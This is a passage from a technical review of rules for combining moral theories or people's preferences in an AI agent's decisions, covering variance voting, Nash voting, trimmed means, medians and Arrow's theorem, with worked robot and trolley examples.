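Like the scores that researchers fit to a person's choices, a moral theory's scores have no fixed zero point or unit. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the theories alone do not contain enough information to compare score differences in one theory with those in another.

An exchange rate between the two units would require some further fact linking them, which might be a case on which the theories agree. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but they agree with utilitarians that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. So perhaps saving a life should count equally in both theories.

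MacAskill and colleagues show that this fails because two cases on which the theories agree can give different exchange rates between them. In one case, Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Saving one of them is worth 9 to a utilitarian who counts years of life, and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's years, so one prioritarian point equals nine utilitarian points. If Annie and Betty are 64, saving one is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian point equals about 17 utilitarian points.

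Some moral theories share a unit. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether chickens matter can both measure importance in human lives. Comparing a utilitarian view with a duty-based one is much harder, because it
requires saying how many saved lives matter as much as one broken duty.

Szabo and colleagues hold that differences in stakes can be real and cannot simply be "normalised away". The robot's deontological scores are large because they represent the force of an obligation. But their formal model assumes a common scale without deriving one, and they based the robot's scores on similar examples in the literature. The ratio of 9,000 to 1 is therefore an illustration of high stakes rather than a measurement of any real deontologist's stakes.

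The opposing view is that when we don't know how to compare stakes across theories, a theory's influence should depend only on its credence. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if a choice matters little under a theory, the calculation should reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which has the higher stakes, so rescaling them misrepresents nothing. Sepielli's objection is also weaker for a society, because each theory represents the residents who hold it, and we can be unfair to them.

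Rescaling can make sense even if stakes are comparable. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they would outweigh everyone else's. Even someone who knew exactly how strong those preferences were might reduce their influence out of fairness. So a defender of rescaling can accept Szabo and colleagues' point about real stakes and reject only the further claim that an agent must give those stakes their full weight.

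### Variance voting

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best available act as equally good and every theory's worst as equally bad. Sepielli and the economist Amartya Sen both thought this choice arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between each theory's best act and its average one. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the choice is not arbitrary if the aim is to give theories *equal say*, so that those with equal credence have equal influence.

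By that standard, equalising the theories' best and worst cases does badly. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or wrong. If the designers equalise the two theories across everything that could happen, a lie is as bad under absolutism as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Sophie would then be forbidden to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

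MacAskill and colleagues recommend *variance voting*, which equalises how spread out each theory's scores are. If μ*ₜ* is the average of theory *t*'s scores and σ*ₜ* is their standard deviation, the rescaled score of act *a* is

*v*ₜ(*a*) = (*t*(*a*) − μ*ₜ*) ÷ σ*ₜ*

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the average squared distance from μ*ₜ*. The agent then applies maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) to the rescaled scores. This helps Sophie because the absolutist theory puts nearly every act at one end of its range or the other, so its standard deviation is large compared with its range. Catastrophes are rare among the utilitarian's options, so the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is small compared with its range, and dividing by it makes ordinary gains and losses count for more.

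MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments for using the variance, drawing on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The first measures how much say a theory has by its distance from theories that give every act the same score and therefore never affect the choice. With two acts, each theory is a point on a graph whose axes show the two scores, and the theories with no say lie along the diagonal. A theory's distance from that line is proportional to its standard deviation, and this holds for any fixed number of acts. Giving theories an equal say therefore means giving them equal standard deviations.

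The argument depends on using straight-line (Euclidean) distance. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that if distance is instead the largest gap on any single act, giving views an equal say means giving them equal ranges, as Lockhart proposed. Defining distance as the sum of the gaps across acts leads to a third method.

The second argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose nobody knows how credence will be distributed, and someone adds a tiny amount to one theory. This might lead the agent to choose a different act, which would be better by that theory's standards. Variance voting is the only method that makes the expected improvement the same for every theory. If one considers only how often the choice changes, and not how much better the new act is, the argument again favors a different method. Both arguments support variance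 voting in what seems their most natural form. This is a reason to prefer it to other kinds of rescaling, but it doesn't prove that one should rescale at all.

### The robot with two options and with three

The robot's utilitarian scores are −1 and −2, with an average of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The deontological scores are −10,000 and −1,000, with an average of −5,500 and a standard deviation of 4,500.

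| Act | Utilitarian, rescaled | Deontological, rescaled | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | +1 | −1 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98 |
| Right room | −1 | +1 | 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 1 = −0.98 |

The robot now goes left, as the 99% want. But it would also go left if utilitarians were only 51% of the country, however high the stakes were for deontologists. With two acts, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the scores, so every theory's scores become +1 and −1. The agent therefore follows whichever side has more credence. This has the same weakness as a majority vote, where a mild preference held by 60% defeats a grave objection from 40%.

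This does protect against fanaticism as Szabo and colleagues define it. If everyone favours the left room, new theories with a total credence below 0.5 cannot reverse the choice between two rooms.

A third option restores some information about stakes. Suppose the robot can save ten people on the left, save nine on the right, or withdraw and save nobody. It has promised the nine that it would return, and under a strict deontological theory only that promise matters. Utilitarianism has 60% of the credence.

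| Act | Utilitarian score | Rescaled | Deontological score | Rescaled | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 10 | 0.82 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.21 |
| Right room | 9 | 0.59 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Withdraw | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.13 |

The robot goes right, although most residents prefer the left. The utilitarians care much less about which room it enters than about whether it enters or withdraws, while the deontologists care only about which room it enters. Multiplying every deontological score by a million would change nothing, because the rule only compares differences within each theory. The 99% would still get their way, since the robot goes left if utilitarians have more than about 90% of the credence.

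### One decision or many

Rescaling afresh for each decision can also make an agent inconsistent. *Statistical normalization methods* gives an example with three acts and three theories:

| Act | Theory R (40%) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *B* | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *C* | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent can choose only between *A* and *B*, it picks *B*, because R and T have 70% of the credence. Between *B* and *C*, it picks *C*, because the views that favor *C* also have 70%. But between *C* and *A*, it picks *A*, because the views that favor *A* have 60%. If the designers rescaled once, over all three acts, the scores would keep their proportions and *C* would beat both *A* and *B*.

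An agent can even make a series of choices that every theory considers worse than an available alternative. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this problem affects variance normalisation and several other rules that avoid comparing theories. Suppose three equally large groups of residents hold different theories, and the robot faces three fires. In each fire, it can do something that two groups consider 1 point better than refusing and the third considers 3 points worse. If it rescales within each fire, it follows the two groups every time. If each group is on the losing side once, every group considers the three acts together 1 point worse than refusing all three (1 + 1 − 3 = −1).

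The alternative, called the *broad* approach, is to rescale over all the decisions an agent might face. *Statistical normalization methods* prefers it because it avoids the cycle and lets some decisions matter more to a theory than others. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the *narrow* approach, which looks only at the current options, partly because nobody knows how an act ranks among all conceivable acts. This is a serious problem for a person, but a less serious one for a robot whose designers can simulate thousands of fires and measure how much each theory's scores usually vary.

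### Voting over a sequence of acts

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) takes roughly this approach. It applies variance voting to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its guiding principle is *proportional say*, which means a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence and should not depend on the scale of its scores.

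An agent that acts in many steps has to consider where each act leads. Let *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) be the total score that theory *t* can expect if the agent takes act *a* in situation *s* and then follows the combined policy. If there are *k* acts and μ*ₜ*(*s*) is their average *Q*, then

σ*ₜ*² = the average over situations of (1/*k*) Σ*ₐ* (*Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) − μ*ₜ*(*s*))²

and the agent takes the act with the largest value of

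Σ*ₜ* *c*(*t*) × (*Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) − μ*ₜ*(*s*)) ÷ σ*ₜ*

Because σ*ₜ* is an average over situations, stakes matter even when there are only two acts. Ecoffet and Lehman's main example is a trolley heading for *X* people, which the agent can divert towards one person. Utilitarianism scores doing nothing at −*X* and diverting at −1. Deontology scores them at 0 and −1, because it counts only the harm the agent causes. Suppose every decision is a choice between these two acts, and *X* is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. The agent then diverts the trolley to save two people only if utilitarianism has more than 84% of the credence, according to the formula. The threshold falls to 57% for saving five people and 37% for saving ten.

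Ecoffet and Lehman also designed a rule called *Nash voting*. A separate learning program represents each theory and casts votes of any size for or against each act. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and takes the act with the highest total. Every program has the same budget for a whole series of decisions, and its votes use up that budget. The programs train against each other until, ideally, none can do better by changing only its own votes. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash. The Nash product, also named after him, is an unrelated bargaining rule.

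The budgets have to be equal. Suppose instead that each theory's budget were proportional to its credence, and the number of votes were the square root of the amount spent. Utilitarianism, with 60% of the credence, would have √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes, and deontology, with 40%, would have √0.4 ≈ 0.63. But if deontology were split into two versions with 20% each, the two together would have 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes and win, though nobody's view of the case had changed.

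### What happened in the trolley worlds

Ecoffet and Lehman tested the rules in small grid worlds with four versions of the trolley dilemma. With a single choice between diverting the trolley and doing nothing, Nash voting always followed the theory with more credence, however many people were on the track, which Ecoffet and Lehman call *stakes insensitivity*. Each program used its whole voting budget on the act its theory ranked highest, because there was no later vote to save for. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row on one budget, without knowing how many people the second would threaten, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, so the stakes of the first began to affect the agent's choice. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes in both cases.

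A second world added the option of pushing a large man onto the track and put two people on the side track. In the table, *X* is 5, both theories have a credence of 0.5, and the last column shows variance voting applied to this one decision.

| Act | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.20 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.39 |
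| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −0.20 |

Diverting the trolley is each theory's second choice and a reasonable compromise. In this calculation, it wins whenever utilitarianism has between 25% and 75% of the credence. In the experiments, variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose it, because the theory with slightly more credence could always outvote the other and secure its first choice. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the programs without information about which opponent they faced, tactical voting became harder and the agent sometimes chose the compromise.

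Variance voting computes each theory's votes from its scores, which prevents tactical voting. MacAskill and colleagues similarly dismiss tactical voting as a problem, but residents of a divided country can misreport their scores, which a theory cannot do. They gain nothing by exaggerating all their scores equally, but they might gain by changing the pattern. Suppose 60% of residents are utilitarians and the agent therefore diverts the trolley. If the utilitarians all pretend that diverting is as bad as doing nothing, scoring both at −5, the agent pushes the man, which is what they wanted.

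In a third world, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Ecoffet and Lehman first trained each theory with Q-learning, a standard method that assumes the theory will choose every later action. The utilitarian theory voted strongly for the lie, but the other theory then often outvoted it on the push. In those cases the agent lied without pushing the man, an outcome neither theory favored. The problem disappeared, apart from rare errors in training, when each theory learned from what the combined policy would do next.

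### The option nobody wants

The last world gave the agent a "doomsday" option that would harm a great many people. It scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it was never the best choice under either theory. But adding it made the variance-voting agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The doomsday option increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, so dividing by that spread shrinks the difference between one death and five.

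In a single decision with *X* = 5 and no doomsday option, the agent diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has more than half the credence. Adding the doomsday option raises that threshold to about 89%. If utilitarianism scored doomsday at −300,000 and deontology still scored it at −10, a credence of about 0.013% in deontology would stop the agent from saving the five. Variance voting was supposed to prevent a tiny minority from deciding, but adding an option that nobody wants can allow it.

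Nash voting was unaffected, since no program spent votes on an option that had no chance of winning. Designers could also delete options that every theory ranks below another. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the doomsday option would remain if even one theory with a little credence favored it.

The number of options also affects each theory's influence. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories whose scores for four acts each have a variance of 54. Splitting one act into two morally equivalent versions raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence. This would happen constantly with a robot, which can enter a room in thousands of slightly different ways. The remedy is to give each option a size and divide that size when the option is split. The designers then have to choose the sizes, which also determine how much a remote catastrophe affects the scale.

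The experiments were small, with only one training run behind each result, and Nash voting often failed to settle. In the unstable cases, Ecoffet and Lehman reported the result they judged most representative of the equilibrium. Variance voting settled in nearly all cases, but they construct an example in which it never settles. The spread of a theory's scores depends on which situations the agent visits, and changing the policy changes those situations, so in this example the agent switches back and forth between policies forever.

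They also reject giving each theory a proportional say by lottery, in which the agent picks a theory at random with probabilities equal to the credences. A theory that had 0.1% of the credence and required shutting down the internet forever would rarely be picked, but over 1,000 independent draws it would have a 63% chance of being picked at least once.

### Later work on common scales

Rescaling has since become routine in training language models on several reward signals, where developers have to add up numbers with different units. *MPO* (2025) describes existing methods that subtract the minimum or, like variance voting, use the mean and standard deviation. It adds that rescaling is particularly important for systems that maximise the lowest reward. If one signal is always below the others, the others have no effect on such a system. The same weakness makes maximin fanatical.

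*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) addresses a problem that can make variance voting unstable. A model's rewards change quickly early in training, and so do their mean and standard deviation. The developers therefore measure both once, on answers from the model before this training starts, and keep them fixed. An agent with several moral theories could do the same, but its behaviour before it had learned to act well by any theory would then permanently determine how the theories' scores are scaled against each other.

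These systems combine measures of quality, not moral views. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) comes closer by combining different people's preferences about who should get a heart. It scales each person's vector of weights to the same length, then averages the vectors. It notes that one could instead scale each person's weights to add up to 1.

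The two methods can give different results. Suppose one person cares only about the years of life a patient would gain, and another cares equally about years gained and years spent waiting. If their arrows have equal length, the average weights are 0.85 and 0.35. If each person's weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25. A patient who would gain four fewer years than another but has waited ten years longer would get the heart under the first method but not under the second. Both methods treat everyone alike, so wanting to give people an equal say is not enough to choose between them.

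Other researchers avoid a common scale. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) treats all the policies an agent could follow as points in a geometric space and measures what share of that space each person likes less than a given policy. A policy might beat 90% of the alternatives for one person and 60% for another, and neither figure changes if a person's rewards are multiplied by a thousand. The agent can then use voting methods that rely only on these shares. However, the shares don't measure how much more a person likes a policy than the ones below it.

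*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) instead ranks the theories themselves. In its main example, a utilitarian theory recommends stealing insulin and an absolutist theory recommends waiting. If the utilitarian theory has priority, the agent steals, however wrong stealing is under the absolutist theory. A lower-ranked theory matters only when the higher-ranked one rates the options equally. If two theories have the same rank, the agent needs another procedure to choose between them. A priority order may suit one person who trusts some theories more than others, but in a divided society it lets the group whose theory ranks first decide everything that group cares about.

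## Trimming extreme scores or taking the median

Rescaling shrinks large scores so that they cannot overwhelm the others. Szabo and colleagues instead leave the scores unchanged and have the agent ignore the most extreme ones. They take the idea from statistics, where a few extreme measurements can pull an average far from the rest of the data. Some sports likewise drop the judges' highest and lowest scores.

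### Removing scores from both ends

One of their two rules is the *k-trimmed highest mean*. Designers first choose a number *k*, which is at least 0 and less than 0.5. It limits how much credence the agent may discard at each end. The agent then does the following for each act:

1. It lists the theories in order of the score they give the act, from lowest to highest.
2. It removes theories from the bottom of the list, one at a time, as long as their total credence is no more than *k*.
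3. It removes theories from the top in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining scores, weighted by credence.

The agent chooses the act with the highest average. If *k* is 0, the agent removes no scores, so the rule is the same as maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

In the smoke-filled hallway, deontology has very high stakes but a credence of only 0.01, so with *k* = 0.1 the robot removes it from the bottom of both lists. Utilitarianism has far too much credence to be removed, so the averages equal its scores, −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, and the robot goes left.

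After trimming, the agent must rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1 before it takes the average. Szabo and colleagues do this in their worked example, where the left room gets −1 rather than 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, but their printed definition omits the step. Rescaling matters because the agent may trim more credence from one act than from another. If every theory scored an act at about 10 and the agent trimmed 20% of the credence without rescaling the rest, the act would get only about 8.

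### The middle score

The other rule, the *highest median*, trims away everything except the median. For each act, the agent finds the score with at most half of the credence below it and at most half above it. If two scores qualify, it averages them. The agent then chooses the act with the highest median.

Suppose three theories with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give an act scores of 2, 5 and 50. The median is 5 and the weighted mean is 22.1. If the last theory's score were 50,000 instead, the mean would rise to about 20,002 but the median would still be 5. In the hallway example, the medians are the utilitarian scores of −1 and −2, so the robot again goes left.

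### What the theorems guarantee

Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is not fanatical at any credence up to *k*, but is fanatical at any credence above it. They also prove that the highest median is not fanatical at any credence below 0.5.

The proofs that a rule resists fanaticism start from a society with a single theory, which scores one act 1 and another 0. Someone then adds new theories with a total credence of at most *k*. The agent trims new scores below the original theory's score from the bottom and those above it from the top, so the new theories have no effect, however extreme they are. They also have no effect under the median rule, because the original theory keeps more than half of the credence and its score is therefore always the median.

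A theory with slightly more credence than *k* survives the trimming and can still dominate if its stakes are high enough, just as under MEC. Under MEC, 112 deontologists in a country of a million were enough to send the robot right. With *k* = 0.1, it would take 100,001. Trimming therefore moves the point at which a minority takes over without making the change more gradual. By choosing *k*, designers decide how large a minority must be before its stakes count at all.

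Under the median, that point is one half. If 51% of residents slightly prefer the left room and 49% think going left would be terribly wrong, the robot goes left. Szabo and colleagues admit that this "may seem a steep price" for avoiding fanaticism. They expect trimming with a moderate *k* to be the best compromise, and leave the choice of *k* to future work.

### A 2% view that still decides

The theorem about the median is weaker than it sounds. In a case that Szabo and colleagues do not discuss, theories U, V and T score two acts, L and R, as follows:

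| Theory | Credence | Act L | Act R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.49 | 10 | 12 |
| V | 0.49 | −10 | −9 |
| T | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| **Median** | | 1 | 0 |

U and V both prefer R, and together they have 98% of the credence. But L has the higher median, so the agent chooses L, which only T prefers, even though T has just 2% of the credence. T reverses the result, since without it the medians would be 0 for L and 1.5 for R. The agent would choose R under MEC, by 1.47 to 0.02. It would also choose R under the trimmed mean with *k* = 0.1, because T is in the middle of both lists and the agent removes nothing.

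The theorem still holds, because a rule is not fanatical if there is at least one society that no small group could dominate, and the society with a single theory is one. The proof therefore covers societies in which one view has a clear majority, but designers are more likely to need help with societies that have no majority view.

T also wins without having much at stake, since its scores for the two acts differ by only one point. It wins because its scores lie between U's, which rate both acts as good, and V's, which rate both as bad. The median protects against views with extreme scores, but it can give a small group in the middle a great deal of power.

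If both of T's scores rise by 20, T gives L 21 and R 20 and still prefers L by one point. Nobody's preferences have changed, but T's scores are now the highest on both lists, so the medians become 10 for L and 12 for R, and R wins.

Under MEC, the same change adds 0.4 to both totals, so the choice stays the same. MEC requires the theories to share a unit but not a zero point. The median requires both, because it compares one theory's score for an act with another theory's score for the same act. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories' levels, units and zero points are comparable. People's choices don't reveal a zero point, so an agent that learned its scores from pairwise comparisons could choose either act in this example, depending on where its software arbitrarily set the zero points.

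Taking the highest median is a weighted version of *majority judgment*, a voting method in which people grade each candidate in words such as "good" or "poor". Researchers could ask people for such grades as well as choices. This would make the levels of people's scores comparable if everyone used the words in the same way, but a strict deontologist and an easy-going utilitarian might not.

Designers could instead shift each theory's scores so that they average zero over the available acts. In the example, the medians are then −0.5 for L and 0.5 for R, so R wins regardless of where T's zero point was. But with only two acts, this turns the median into a majority vote. With more than two, each theory's zero point depends on which acts are available, so adding an act that nobody wants could change the result.

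### An act that everyone prefers can lose

The trimmed mean has a different flaw. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and three theories score acts A and B:

| Theory | Credence | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 9.9 | 100 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.6 | 10 | 10.1 |
| **Trimmed mean, removing whole theories** | | 6.99 | 6.77 |
| **Trimmed mean, removing exactly 0.2 at each end** | | 8.32 | 8.43 |

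Every theory scores B higher than A, but Szabo and colleagues' rule chooses A. For act A, Y gives the lowest score and Z the highest. Each has more than 0.2 of the credence, so the agent removes neither score. For act B, the agent removes X's score because it is the highest and X has a credence of only 0.1, and this lowers B's average.

This breaks the requirement that if every theory scores one act above another, the combined ranking must do so too. Szabo and Modgil call this requirement the *weak Pareto principle* and say that people often regard it as uncontroversial.

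The agent can fix this by trimming exactly 0.2 of the credence from each end, removing part of a theory's weight where necessary. For act A, it removes 0.2 of Y's weight and 0.2 of Z's. For act B, it removes 0.2 of Y's weight at the bottom, and all of X's and 0.1 of Z's at the top. B now wins. More generally, if every theory scores B above A, the score at each position in B's sorted list is higher than the score at the same position in A's. The agent averages the same middle portion of the list for every act, so B always wins. The median satisfies the principle for the same reason.

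Exact trimming also stops the result from depending on how finely researchers divide the theories, a problem that MacAskill and colleagues raised with following the theory with the most credence. Take a milder version of the hallway, with *k* = 0.1. Utilitarianism has a credence of 0.89 and scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, while deontology has a credence of 0.11 and scores them −20 and −10. If the robot removes only whole theories, it keeps deontology, whose credence exceeds *k*. The averages are −3.09 for the left room and −2.88 for the right, so the robot goes right. If researchers then split deontology into two nearly identical versions with a credence of 0.055 each, the robot removes one of them, the averages become about −2.11 and −2.47, and it goes left. With exact trimming, the averages are about −1.24 and −2.10 whether or not researchers split the theory. Exact trimming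 also still prevents groups with a credence of up to *k* from dominating in the society that the proof uses.

### People who exaggerate

Exact trimming limits how much residents can gain by exaggerating their stakes. If the residents who exaggerate have no more than *k* of the total weight, an act's trimmed mean stays between the lowest and highest scores that everyone else gives it. A group with more than *k* of the weight can push the trimmed mean without limit. The median stays within the same range as long as the residents who exaggerate have less than half the weight.

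People can still gain by exaggerating within those limits. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) explains that a judge who gives a favourite the highest score raises the average even if the panel drops that score, because another judge's high score then stays in. Suppose four judges give a skier 80, 82, 84 and 86, and the fifth thinks the run deserves 83. If the fifth judge gives 83, the average is 83, whether or not the panel drops the highest and lowest scores. If the fifth judge gives 100 instead, the plain average rises to 86.4, but the trimmed average rises only to 84.

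The median removes the temptation to exaggerate when people are choosing a single number. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that people can then never do better than by naming their true favourite, provided that they like a result less the further it is from that favourite in either direction. Someone who wants a number higher than the median cannot raise the median by naming an even higher one. They could move it only by naming a number below it, which would take the result further from what they want.

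In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) asked whether milder trimming also encourages honesty. In their model, an odd number of people each name a number between 0 and 1. They looked for outcomes where no group could make all its members better off by changing its answers together. In these outcomes, under every trimming rule except the median, people who want a higher result answer 1 and people who want a lower result answer 0.

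Suppose five residents are deciding what share of a budget should go to protecting medical supplies, and their favourite shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The model gives these results:

| Rule | If everyone is honest | If everyone is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Louis and colleagues then tested the same three rules in a laboratory with groups of five people. As the model predicted, more trimming moved the results away from the middle of the scale and towards the median person's favourite. People exaggerated under both kinds of mean, though a little less when the rule dropped the extreme answers, and were more honest under the median.

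Krumer and colleagues found a larger effect outside the laboratory, in 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, a sport in which judges rate jumps and tricks. Up to 2018, the result was the average of five judges' scores. From the 2018/19 season, panels usually had six judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.43 points more than the other judges did in men's competitions, and 0.58 points more in women's. Afterwards, they gave 0.10 points less in men's competitions and 0.21 more in women's. In the full analysis, favouritism was statistically significant before the change but mostly not after it.

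This is encouraging, but the judges had a reason to be honest that residents answering an anonymous survey lack. The official results show everyone which judge's score the panel dropped, so a biased judge risks embarrassment. A year after the rule change, the sport also introduced an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between judges' scores, which may explain some of the improvement.

Moulin's result also doesn't carry over to choosing the act with the highest median, because residents score several acts rather than naming one number. Suppose three residents honestly score act A at 8, 5 and 3 and act B at 6, 9 and 4. The medians are 5 and 6, so B wins, and two of the three residents prefer it. But if the first resident, who prefers A, scores B at 0 instead of 6, B's median falls to 4 and A wins. Scoring B at minus a million would have the same effect. So people gain nothing by claiming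 ever higher stakes, but they can sometimes gain by misreporting their scores.

### A family of averages

The mean and the median also belong to a larger family of rules. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the result that is closest to everyone's views. If person *i* gives a number *x*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, the result is the number *s* that makes this sum as small as possible:

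Σ *w*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *s*|*ᵖ*

The designers choose *p*. With *p* = 1, the result is the median. With *p* = 2, large distances count for much more, and the result is the weighted mean. As *p* approaches infinity, only the largest distance matters, so the result is halfway between the lowest and highest numbers, whatever the weights. For five people with equal weights who answer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, the three results are 2, 4 and 7.

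Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 "utilitarian" because it minimises people's total distance from the result, and *p* = ∞ "egalitarian" because it minimises the distance for the person furthest from it. The first label is confusing here because MEC, which adds up weighted scores much as a utilitarian adds up well-being, corresponds to *p* = 2.

They illustrate the method with 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They measure the strength of each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of people who say that religion is important in their lives. A result above 0.5 favours religiosity. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues extend the example to *p* = 2 and *p* = 3 in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024).

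| *p* | Every country has equal weight | Countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 (mean) | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ (midpoint) | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When the same survey answers are weighted by population, the median favours permissiveness and the midpoint favours religiosity. The method also combines judgements of particular acts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Religious citizens' combined judgement of adoption by same-sex couples, again weighted by population, is 0.007 with *p* = 1 and −0.128 with *p* = 2. Lera-Leri and colleagues present the example as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Europe.

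The midpoint of 0.58 depends on only two countries, Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22. Georgia has less than 1% of the population of the 34 countries, but it has as much influence on the result as Czechia, while Germany has none. So *p* = ∞ is the opposite of trimming, because it ignores everyone except the people at the two ends, and those at either end can move the result by exaggerating.

In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) nevertheless recommend *p* = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a small group, such as whether to replace stairs with ramps. They recommend the median when a city consults a representative group of residents with broadly shared priorities. But *p* = ∞ favours people with unusual answers, who are not always the people with most to lose. If most residents mildly support ramps, the outlier might be someone who strongly opposes them.

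Lera-Leri and colleagues' second case shows how much the median can leave out. Residents of a Dutch municipality judged six energy policies, and the researchers worked out which of five values each person connected with each policy, recording a 1 for a connection and a 0 for none. For example, 45.2% of the 795 people connected leadership with the policy of letting the municipality take charge. No connection reached 50%, so the median was 0 for every value and policy, as if nobody had seen any connection. The mean still reflected the percentage of people who made each connection. The midpoint was 0.5 everywhere, because at least one person had made each connection and at least one had not.

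The same thing can happen to the weights people give their values. If three residents each care about a single, different value, the median weight on each of the three values is zero. An agent that used these medians would give no weight to any of the values, even though each resident cares about one of them. Applying the median to whole acts, as Szabo and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

A single result may also represent nobody when people fall into distinct camps. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, propose seeking several agreements instead. Each participant has a limit on how far they will move from their own view. The algorithm links participants who are within each other's limits, gradually moves their views closer together, and drops a link if the two views end up too far apart. Each group that remains linked settles on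 its own agreement.

With the tightest limits the researchers tried, the European countries formed 11 groups, and with the loosest they formed one. Limits in between produced two groups, a more permissive one of mainly western countries and a more religious one of mostly eastern countries plus Italy and Portugal. The agreements were closer to the countries' own views than Lera-Leri and colleagues' single result was. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because smaller groups of similar countries can always agree on something closer to each member's view. The researchers also calculated the limits from the distances between countries' views, so the limits don't show how far anyone would compromise. Separate agreements could work for energy policies that vary by district, but an agent that needs one policy for everybody would still have to combine the agreements.

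## Combining moral rankings by unanimity, voting or bargaining

Adding, rescaling and trimming all require a score for every act. An agent could instead use only each person's ranking of the acts. Rankings have no units, so researchers can learn them without a common scale, and nobody gains influence by claiming that an enormous amount is at stake. The difficulty is combining many people's rankings into one.

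### Arrow's theorem and the Unanimity Rule

The obvious method is a majority vote on each pair of acts. Suppose three residents rank three things the robot could do in the burning hospital:

| Resident | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Save the insulin | Save the patient | Withdraw |
| Emil | Save the patient | Withdraw | Save the insulin |
| Farah | Withdraw | Save the insulin | Save the patient |

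Two of the three prefer the insulin over the patient, two prefer the patient over withdrawing, and two prefer withdrawing over the insulin. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no act beats both of the others.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule must produce a complete and consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are, respect unanimous preferences, and compare any two acts using only people's rankings of those two. With three or more acts and at least two people, every such rule makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

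Adler avoids this result by letting the combined ranking leave some acts unranked, and then asks which rules satisfy five axioms:

- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone ranks one act above another, the combined ranking does too.
- *Intermediate Pareto*: if everyone considers one act at least as good as another, the combined ranking does too.
- *Anonymity*: everyone counts equally, so it makes no difference who holds which ranking.
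- *Independence*: the combined ranking of two acts depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- *Universal Domain*: the rule must work for every combination of consistent rankings.

With three or more acts, only the *Unanimity Rule* satisfies all five. Under this rule, one act is at least as good as another if and only if everyone considers it at least as good.

The three residents illustrate why. Suppose Dina and Emil could override Farah on one pair, so that the insulin ranks above the patient whenever they prefer it and she doesn't. Suppose also that all three rank the patient above withdrawing. The combined ranking then puts the insulin above the patient and the patient above withdrawing, so it must put the insulin above withdrawing. This follows however Farah compares the insulin with withdrawing, so by Independence Dina and Emil can override her on that pair as well. Repeating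 the argument extends their power to every pair, and Anonymity gives the same power to any two residents. The rankings in the table would then produce a circle again.

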